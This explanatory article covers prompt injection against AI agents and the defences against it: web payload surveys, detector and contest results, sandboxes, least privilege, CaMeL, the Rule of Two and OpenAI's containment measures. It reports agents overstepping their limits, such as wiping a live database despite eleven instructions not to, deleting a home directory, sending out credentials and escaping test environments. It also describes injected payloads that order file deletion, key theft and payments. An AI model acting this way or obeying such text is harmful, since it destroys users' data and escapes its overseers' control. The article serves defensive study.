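
The most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious text between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 25,000 pages to 33,000 or from 25 to 33, which could easily be the work of one or two people. Google's description of the individual categories suggests small numbers. The survey also left out most social media and any injection that avoided the usual phrases, so it gives little indication of the total.

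Forcepoint, a security company, looked for live examples instead of measuring a rate, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten. One was a command to delete files and folders, aimed at coding assistants that can run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several others, including a request for the agent's secret API key (the password a program uses to reach an online service), complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and a false claim that a page's copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about it.

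Sewani considers the PayPal example a weapon ready for use because it specified the amount, address and steps. That is a reasonable reading of the author's intention, but the details don't show that any agent paid. Neither survey measured how often agents obeyed the instructions they read.

The surveys differ slightly on who is responsible. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than lone experiments. But the phrases are widely published, so different people could have copied them independently.

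### How often agents obey

Claude's refusal to follow the jqwik order is one observation of one agent, and the order was easy to recognise. It opened with a close variant of a phrase that both surveys searched for, and it appeared among test results, where instructions to the reader don't belong.

A README file, which introduces a software project, is a harder case because much of it normally consists of instructions, such as which commands to run to install the program. Researchers who hid harmful instructions in README files reported in March 2026 that their highest success rate was 85%. None of the 15 people who reviewed the files noticed anything wrong, but that is a small group. If one reviewer in six would normally spot such an instruction, all 15 would still miss it about 6% of the time.

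The difference between the two cases probably comes more from the setting than from the strength of the wording. A model can learn to treat any command in a test log as suspicious, because it loses nothing by ignoring it. But to install software, an agent has to follow some of the commands in the README, so it must judge whether a particular step is a normal part of the installation. A human reviewer who has never used the software may not be able to tell either.

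A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who reaches many agents, and the attacker doesn't need to know which ones will obey. If agents obey a hidden order once in every 1,000 readings, and a popular library prints it in 200,000 test runs by agents, they would obey it about 200 times.

The damage an obedient agent can do depends on its permissions. Sewani rates an assistant that can only summarise pages as low risk, and one that can run commands or make payments as high risk. In the altered Amazon Q, the intruder's command gave the agent the permissions it needed as well as the order to delete files. The jqwik message could not grant permissions, so an agent that had to ask before deleting files would still have needed its user's approval. The user could then have seen the instruction that the terminal had erased.

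## What input validation can and cannot catch

A check on the test log could have kept the jqwik instruction from reaching any agent, but it would have needed a rule to distinguish such an instruction from ordinary output. Such rules are easy to write for dates and tables of numbers, but nobody has found one that works reliably for English prose.

### Validation as recognition

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats the acceptable inputs to a program as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings that a grammar defines. Validation is then recognition, which means checking whether an input belongs to the set. The program should do this before any other code acts on the input, and reject whatever doesn't belong. Supporters call the approach language-theoretic security.

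A validation rule for a delivery date might accept only digits in the form YYYY-MM-DD, with limits on the month and day. Every accepted input is then ten characters long, so the rule keeps out compression bombs, database commands and instructions to AI agents, even if its author has never heard of them.

Many programs instead scatter their input checks through the code that processes the input. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this shotgun parsing. Suppose a payroll program reads a file with one employee per line, pays each employee as it reads, and finds a letter where a digit belongs on line 300. It has already made 299 payments from a file it should have rejected.

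Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 flaws recorded over 18 months in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them, and attributed 13 of those mainly to shotgun parsing. The figure of 35 may be too high, because they advocate this approach and judged the flaws in hindsight. Even half that number would be a large share for a library used mainly for cryptography.

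Some formats are harder to check than others. A program can recognise a date with a fixed amount of memory, but to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one, it needs memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. If a format can hold programs, as PDF can hold JavaScript, no checker can work out in every case what an input will do. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the simplest format that will do the job. Safetensors follows this principle by leaving out pickle's ability to call functions.

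A check can also fail because the next program reads the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe an attack on the certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker requests a certificate for a name made up of PayPal's address, an invisible character and a domain the attacker owns. The issuing authority reads the whole name and signs the certificate. A vulnerable browser treats the invisible character as the end of the name, so it accepts the certificate as PayPal's.

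### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A programmer can write a check as an allowlist, which accepts only the inputs it describes, or as a denylist, which rejects only the inputs it describes. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a number that must be between 0 and 10. The allowlist accepts an input that is at least 0 and at most 10, while the denylist rejects an input that is below 0 or above 10 and accepts everything else.

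In JavaScript, a denylist that rejects values below 0 or above 10 differs from an allowlist that accepts only values from 0 to 10, because the language has a special value called "not a number". A program gets this value if, for example, it tries to convert a word into a number. The value isn't below 0, above 10 or anywhere in between, so the denylist accepts it and the allowlist rejects it. The allowlist would therefore protect a programmer who had never thought of this case.

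*CWE-20*, MITRE's catalogue entry on poor input validation, recommends allowlists but says denylists can still help detect attacks and reject badly malformed input. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist, while PickleScan's catalogue of dangerous functions is a denylist. *CWE-20* also advises decoding input before checking it, because an attacker may otherwise hide a forbidden character in encoded form.

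### The firewall rule that used up Cloudflare's processors

A check has to read every input, so a faulty check can do as much damage as an attack. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, runs a firewall that compares web requests with thousands of rules describing known attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how one new rule brought the network down for 27 minutes.

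At 13:42 UTC an automatic system sent the rule to Cloudflare's machines around the world within seconds. The company was only testing the rule, so it would not have blocked anything, but the machines still had to compare requests with it. These comparisons soon used nearly all the processor time available for web traffic. Traffic fell by about 80%, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Engineers at first suspected a new kind of attack. They traced the problem to the firewall at 14:00 and switched it off at 14:07, and traffic was normal again by 14:09.

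The rule contained a regular expression, a compact notation for describing patterns in text. The harmful part amounted to any text (A), then any text (B), then an equals sign, then any text (C). B is redundant, because A alone would match the same inputs, but it gives the matching software many more ways to divide up the text. Cloudflare's software tried these one at a time and returned to an earlier choice whenever it got stuck, which is known as backtracking. On the three characters x=x, it works like this:

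1. A takes all three characters, which leaves no equals sign to find.
2. A takes "x=". B takes the last x, then tries taking nothing. Neither choice leaves an equals sign next.
3. A takes only the first x. B takes "=x", then only "=", and the search fails both times.
4. B takes nothing. The equals sign now comes next, and C takes the remaining x.

The software looks for the equals sign six times and fails five times. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps, including every small move. For a text of n characters that begins with "x=", the number of attempts is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. If the text has no equals sign, the software also repeats the search from each later character. The number of attempts is then (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6, so doubling the length of a long text multiplies the work by about eight.

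| Text | Attempts to find the equals sign | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| x=x | 6 | 23 |
| x=xx | 10 | 33 |
| x=xxx | 15 | 45 |
| x= followed by 20 more x's | 253 | 555 |
| 20 x's and no equals sign | 1,771 | 4,067 |

At 1,000 characters, an unremarkable length for a web request, the last formula gives about 168 million attempts.

In 1968, Ken Thompson published a way to avoid backtracking. The software keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that it could have reached, and updates the whole list as it reads each character. After the first x in x=x, it could be in A or B. After the equals sign, it could be in A, B or C, and reaching C means the text matches. It reads each character only once, so doubling the text at most doubles the work. RE2 and Rust's matching software both guarantee this, and Cloudflare decided to switch to one of them. Both lack a few features that backtracking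 software can offer, such as patterns that require an earlier piece of text to appear again.

The pattern that used too much processor time was one of eleven causes on Graham-Cumming's list. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against such patterns while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use. The tests checked which requests the rules blocked, but not how long the rules took to run. Cloudflare released most software in stages, starting with a site that only its employees used, but it exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The outage also disabled the system that engineers used to log in to their own control panel, which delayed the shutdown.

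### The oversized file of November 2025

Another Cloudflare outage, on 18 November 2025, began with a file that the company had generated itself. Cloudflare uses a model to score requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. The model uses a list of features, the traits of a request it considers, and Cloudflare sends its machines a new list every few minutes.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The query that produced the list retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, the query also returned duplicate entries from a second database, and the list grew from its normal size of about 60 features to more than 200.

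The software that handles web traffic reserved memory for at most 200 features. When the list exceeded that limit, the software correctly produced an error. But the programmers had written the code assuming this error would never occur, so the program crashed. Websites began to fail at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic did not recover until 14:30. For part of that time the network kept recovering and failing again, because only some parts of the database produced the bad list. This pattern made engineers suspect an attack.

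The software had no fallback for a file that failed the check. If it had kept using the previous list, it could have continued running with slightly outdated bot scores. Engineers eventually restored service similarly, by distributing an earlier file. An older version of the software, which some customers still used, did not crash but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors. Checking the file before distributing it could have protected customers on both versions.

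Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that the wider repair programme was complete. According to Cloudflare, this work would have prevented both the November outage and another on 5 December 2025.

### Checks that still work on text for a language model

Software that passes text to a language model can apply many of the same checks. It can reject a document that is too long, confirm that a supposed image really is one, and refuse bytes that don't form valid characters.

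Input validation can also remove characters that people can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes many with no visible shape, and an attacker can use them to hide text from a human reviewer but not from a model. But removing all of them would damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them too, so the software needs a list of which ones to keep.

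Sometimes a developer can avoid giving an agent free text. If the agent needs only the delivery date from a supplier's email, ordinary software can extract the date, check it and pass on just those ten characters, which leaves no room for an instruction. But people mostly use language models for material without a fixed form, such as letters, reports and web pages.

No check of a sentence's form can tell whether it is an order or information. "Delete the old backups before Friday" is an order if the user types it, but information if it appears in an email that the user wants summarised. It is an order again if it appears in a to-do list that the user has asked the agent to work through.

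### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. A web page might ask for a customer's name and insert it into an SQL command that looks up the customer's balance. If the program simply joins the pieces of text, a visitor can type more SQL after the name, and the database may run that too. The visitor might then see or change other customers' records. Sassaman and colleagues regard this attack, called SQL injection, as a failure of recognition, because the database accepts a command that is valid SQL but that this application should never send.

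OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit software security group, recommends parameterised queries. The developer writes the command with a blank where a customer's name belongs and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever it receives there as a name, so if an attacker types SQL, it searches for a customer with that text as their name. Some parts of a command, such as the name of a table, can't be sent separately, and OWASP recommends an allowlist for those.

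In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against expecting a cure for prompt injection equivalent to the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by enforcing the distinction a database makes between commands and data. A language model handles both in the same way. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. Labelling the CV as data only makes the model less likely to follow that instruction.

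David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

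The argument is strong for current models, which have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It doesn't prove that such a boundary is impossible, and David C claims only that there may never be a complete fix. The history of SQL injection is still discouraging. Engineers have a dependable remedy for it, but David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL, and that it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the flaw rare.

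### How well injection detectors work

Many developers use a detector, usually a small AI model that estimates whether text contains an injection. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for hundreds of simulated tasks with no attacker present, so any alarm was false, and then planted published attacks in the data and repeated the calls.

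The detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of the harmless results. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with near certainty. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. It would have stopped 69% of the tasks, because a task produced three or four results on average and a single alarm was enough to stop it. The same detector had flagged only about 1% of ordinary business emails.

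Liu also measured how many attacks each detector caught when set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the results for five detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
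| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get almost no protection against the AgentDojo attacks. PIGuard's training data probably explains the difference. It included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, although not the particular attacks in Liu's test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside the results of tool calls. PIGuard caught 52% of the planted texts that used those 53 attacks and 56% of those that used the other nine. It seems to have learned how attacks look in certain kinds of document rather than how to tell whether a sentence is an order.

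Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the test attacks in that data. But even a detector this good can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 results contain attacks. A detector that catches 82% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 82 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

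### How well models resist injections themselves

Developers also train models to disregard instructions in outside text. A public contest gives some idea of how well models resist such instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models from late 2025. Each contestant controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in the reply to the user.

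Contestants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least occasionally. The success rate ranged from 0.5% (about one in 200 attempts) against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% (about one in 12) against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Success rates stayed roughly constant throughout the contest, so contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

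The contest doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training, because the models differ in many other ways. Contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which a real attacker often wouldn't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But some methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need a new method for every target.

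### Whether an imperfect filter is worth having

Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who adapted to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did adapt. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

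A filter that misses some attacks can still be useful if it forces attackers to make more attempts. A detector that catches 82% of attacks lets through 18%, so an attacker needs about 5.6 times as many attempts for each success, while a detector that catches 2% adds almost nothing. If the 82% detector's mistakes were independent of the model's, adding it to Claude Opus 4.5 would raise the 200 attempts to about 1,100. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, because an order that reads like routine business correspondence may fool both.

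More attempts also give the defender more chances to notice an attack. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, and recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. This works only if the attacker practises on the company's own system. Many of the detectors that Liu tested are free to download, so an attacker could rehearse against a private copy without leaving a trace. Extra attempts also take little effort for someone who can post the same text on thousands of web pages.

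Filters are likely to help most against careless attackers who reuse well-known wording, like many of those in Google's survey of the web. David C warns developers not to rely on blocking known phrases or trust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Liu recommends combining detectors with controls outside the model, because even the best detectors missed most injections unrelated to the user's task.

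## Sandboxes and limits on what a system may do

Designers of controls outside the model assume that some harmful inputs will get past every check. A sandbox can prevent damage even if nobody has recognised the attack. It applies the same limits whether a command to delete files came from a hidden line in a test log, a backdoored model or a careless user.

Agents also cause damage without an attacker. ITmedia's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old project. The agent ran a command that deleted the user's home directory, which holds their personal files. In another case, an agent on the programming service Replit wiped a live database and destroyed more than 1,200 records, although its user had told it eleven times not to change anything. Those instructions were only text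 in the model's context. A database account without permission to delete records would have blocked the deletion whatever command the agent ran.

### The layers of a sandbox

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own area of memory. A developer can run risky work, such as opening a stranger's archive, in a separate process and then add further restrictions.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
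|---|---|---|
| Separate process | A crash in the archive reader doesn't bring down the whole mail server | The reader can still open any file that its user can |
| File restrictions | The program can't change files outside chosen folders | It can damage the files inside them |
| Network restrictions | The program can't send data to, or download malware from, unapproved servers | It can misuse an approved server |
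| Caps on processor time and memory | A compression bomb or an endless loop ends at the limit | The interrupted job remains unfinished |
| Virtual machine | A program that takes over the operating system inside the machine still can't reach the rest of the real computer | It can change any folder that the owner shares with the machine |

A virtual machine is software that imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. It separates programs more strongly than restrictions on a shared operating system do, but takes longer to start and uses more memory.

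File and network restrictions depend on each other. As Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out, an agent with unlimited network access could send out the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines, and an agent with unlimited file access could escape the sandbox and so gain network access.

Network restrictions are especially useful when the model has no reason to refuse. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. A filter for injected text had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. Blocking unapproved servers or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would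 have stopped the theft.

A sandbox that limits an agent to approved servers can still leak data through one of them. A hidden instruction in a file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork can't work without contacting that service, so Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own credential, in addition to checking its destination. Anthropic found that established sandboxing software had held up across its products, but the parts it had built itself had failed.

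### An order to delete the home directory

Suppose that a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The sandbox lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder, and a file in that folder contains a planted order to delete the home directory. If the model falls for it, the following happens:

1. The agent reads the file. The sandbox permits this, and the order enters the model's context.
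2. The model treats the order as part of its task and requests a command to delete the home directory.
3. The agent's software starts a new process for the command, with the sandbox's restrictions already in force.
4. The deletion tool asks the operating system to remove a file outside the project. The operating system checks the file's location against the restrictions and returns an error.
5. The tool tries the next file and gets the same error. If it starts another program to do the deleting, that program is under the same restrictions.
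6. The errors go into the model's context. The model may report them, try something else or ask the user to let it run the command outside the sandbox.

The operating system refuses the deletion without interpreting the planted sentence, so rewording the sentence doesn't help the attacker. But developers often keep their projects inside the home directory. When the deletion tool reaches the project folder, the sandbox lets it delete its files, because the agent needs permission to change them.

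How much the developer loses then depends on finer restrictions. By default, Codex keeps a project's .git folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. That folder holds the saved versions of the code, so the developer could restore any of them but would lose work done since the last one.

An agent could also make a small harmful change to the project, which is harder to notice than a deletion and might do its damage later, when the developer runs the code outside the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and relies on the model's training as another layer of protection. Reviewing the agent's changes before running them also helps, although reviewers can miss a few bad lines.

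### What coding agents allow by default

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands change files in the project folder and contact approved servers without asking. Anything else needs the user's approval. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, Codex and Cursor also had built-in sandboxes by October 2026. Their makers have to decide how much ordinary work the sandboxes may obstruct. Codex blocks network access by default, so it can't download packages a project needs. It can read most files on the computer because programming tools depend on software outside the project. Some of those files may contain passwords or API keys, but a command can't upload them directly while the network is off.

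*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) in a separate Linux environment. Commands there can access only the folders and servers that the user has chosen.

### Why approval requests lose their value

Asking a person to approve each risky action is less safe than it seems, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's records showed that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and a later figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rates alone don't prove carelessness.

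ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for an experiment, without the testers knowing what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one permission request displayed an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

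The testers worked in a study environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. That is less likely to explain why they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers also added little to the classifier. They refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

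Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. It still recommends running auto mode inside a sandbox, because the mode's classifier misses some dangerous actions.

Frequent requests for approval can also drive users to turn protection off, which OpenAI gives as a reason for a similar feature in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the feature with 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted the user, and approved 713. After four of the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person who sees three requests instead of 720 is more likely to read them, but an attacker may be able to mislead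 the reviewing agent too.

### Least privilege for agents

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The access token stolen from Amazon's build system gave more access than that, because it allowed changes to code that the system only needed to read.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that repairs a fault in a company's private code. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and propose a change, but it can't add the change to the product. If text in the project leads the agent to disable a security test, the harmful change remains a proposal. The guide recommends enforcing each limit as close as possible to the thing it protects. For example, the payment system itself should block a payment above the limit.

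Access rules can be too broad even when every part looks reasonable. In an example from the guide, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription it needs is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract. A rule based on the task would let the agent pay approved invoices and refer any new commitment to a person.

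An agent can often use a credential without holding it. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent's sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to GitHub. The proxy checks that the agent is changing the permitted branch, a separate line of work within the project, and then adds the real access token. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can misuse that branch during the session, but can't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

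### CaMeL's two models

A sandbox can't enforce every useful limit. If it lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still put private data into an ordinary-looking message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes. Stopping that requires a record of where the message's contents came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps such a record. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

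1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address.
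4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user's rules already accept, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

If the email contains an order to delete files, the order has no effect because the program has no step that deletes files. The attacker can still get the second model to return a false address for Bob. Willison's original design would have used that address, but CaMeL's rule catches it unless the address belongs to someone the user already trusts.

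This partly protects a language model in the way a parameterised query protects a database, because untrusted text can fill a blank in the plan but can't add a command to it. An attacker can still put a falsehood into a summary, since the method doesn't check whether the text is true. It also doesn't suit a request to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, because the planning model would have to read the list to know which steps to write.

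### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) measured CaMeL's effect on five models, using 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Tasks fail partly because CaMeL's planning model has to write its program without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, notice that the dates are in an unexpected format and adjust. CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance, so the researchers added descriptions of what each tool returns. The performance of stronger models probably drops less because they write better programs.

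The team ran these tests without any rules on where data may flow, so the losses come from separating the two models. Adding rules would block more actions, and more tasks might then fail. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. If the rules are too strict, users will face frequent approval requests and stop reading the requests.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested it on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Input rose from 1.8 million tokens to 2.95 million, and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The agent had up to five attempts at each task with the defence on, which may explain part of the increase. The tasks with CaMeL cost $5.40 in total, including $3.90 for the planning model. An extra check on what was on the screen raised the total to $11.57.

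### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it could fail when several agents worked together, even if each used CaMeL, because one agent could pass untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

The test used 949 planted attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test can't show how much the system would help such a model against a more inventive attacker.

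*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), another successor, checks the planning model's program before running any of it. In the paper's example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and, if one lacks the approval step, has the planning model repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may also reject some safe programs.

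*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about an agent with two models and tagged data. In its example, the second model reads private notes and a public email. The proof shows that the interpreter never sends out anything based on the notes, whatever the second model does. A detector with a 99% success rate cannot guarantee this. The proof covers only one program, and it does not hold if an outsider can see the full contents of refused requests.

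### The Rule of Two

A developer can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without building an interpreter. The rule is that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that reads mail from strangers, has access to the user's private inbox and can send messages on its own could follow a hidden instruction in a spam message and send the user's private mail to the attacker. Removing any one of these three properties prevents the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the private inbox, or need a person's approval before it writes to anyone new. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties only under supervision, such as human approval.

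Meta's Rule of Two applies to the whole agent, while CaMeL tracks each piece of data. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's payment details would need approval for every booking under the Rule of Two. CaMeL could allow a booking without approval if the hotel, dates and amount all came from the user. The Rule of Two is much easier to check, because a developer can list the agent's tools.

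The rule targets the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but smaller ones can still occur. An agent that reads a test log and edits an unimportant project has only two of the properties, yet it could still obey the jqwik order and delete the tests. An agent that only reads web pages has one, but a decoy puzzle could still waste its tokens. Meta recommends combining the rule with least privilege and other defences. The rule's supervised option also relies on people reading approval requests, and the experiment with 1,053 testers suggests they often don't.

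### Keeping the work going

Isolation alone doesn't keep a service available, and it can interrupt it. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine, which now runs only the code that the agent executes. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault.

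Backups limit the damage when an agent deletes files it had permission to change, but only if the agent can't delete the backups too. Omega lost its programs because Lloyd controlled the backup tapes. An agent that manages a company's cloud account may also be able to delete the backups stored there, so they should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open. The company also needs copies from several dates. If it keeps only seven nightly copies and notices a harmful change on the tenth day, every copy contains the change. Cowork can share a folder in a mode that lets the agent write files but not delete them, but the agent can still destroy a document by overwriting it.

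Staged releases limit how many systems a bad update can reach. A company with 1,000 agents could install each new package or set of instructions on ten of them first. An instruction like the one in jqwik would then reach 1% of the agents before the company decided whether to update the rest. This works for payloads that act soon and visibly, but a week's trial would miss a time bomb set for next year or a backdoor triggered by something the ten test agents never encounter.

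Restarting an agent helps only if it starts without the text that caused the failure. The test string returned each time Tom restarted because it was in his saved context. Anthropic warns that agents now keep more material between sessions, including memories and project instructions, and that an injection saved there returns every time the agent starts. An operator can keep dated copies of the agent's memory and restore one from before the trouble began, but the agent then loses anything useful it has recorded since.

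An operator also has to cut off a compromised agent's access, which means both ending its task and cancelling its credentials. According to OpenAI's guide for companies, ending a task may leave a credential working in another service, while cancelling the credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Some work can't wait for the repair, so a fallback that doesn't use AI is worth keeping. Conventional software can pay invoices that exactly match an approved order, and staff can handle the rest. This is slower than an agent, but it keeps working when a string stops the language model or the token budget runs out. The company has to test the fallback occasionally, since staff who haven't processed an invoice by hand for two years may have forgotten how.

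### OpenAI's containment changes

In 2026, some AI agents got out of their developers' test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI concluded that a sandbox alone isn't enough to contain a highly capable model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, inside several layers of restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and network boundaries. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

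For each research job that uses agents, OpenAI also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about the job's risks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service called Control Room that can stop a job. Every job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated, and the model can produce nothing more for that job. Researchers often change the code of their own jobs, so OpenAI put the check in the software that all jobs share.

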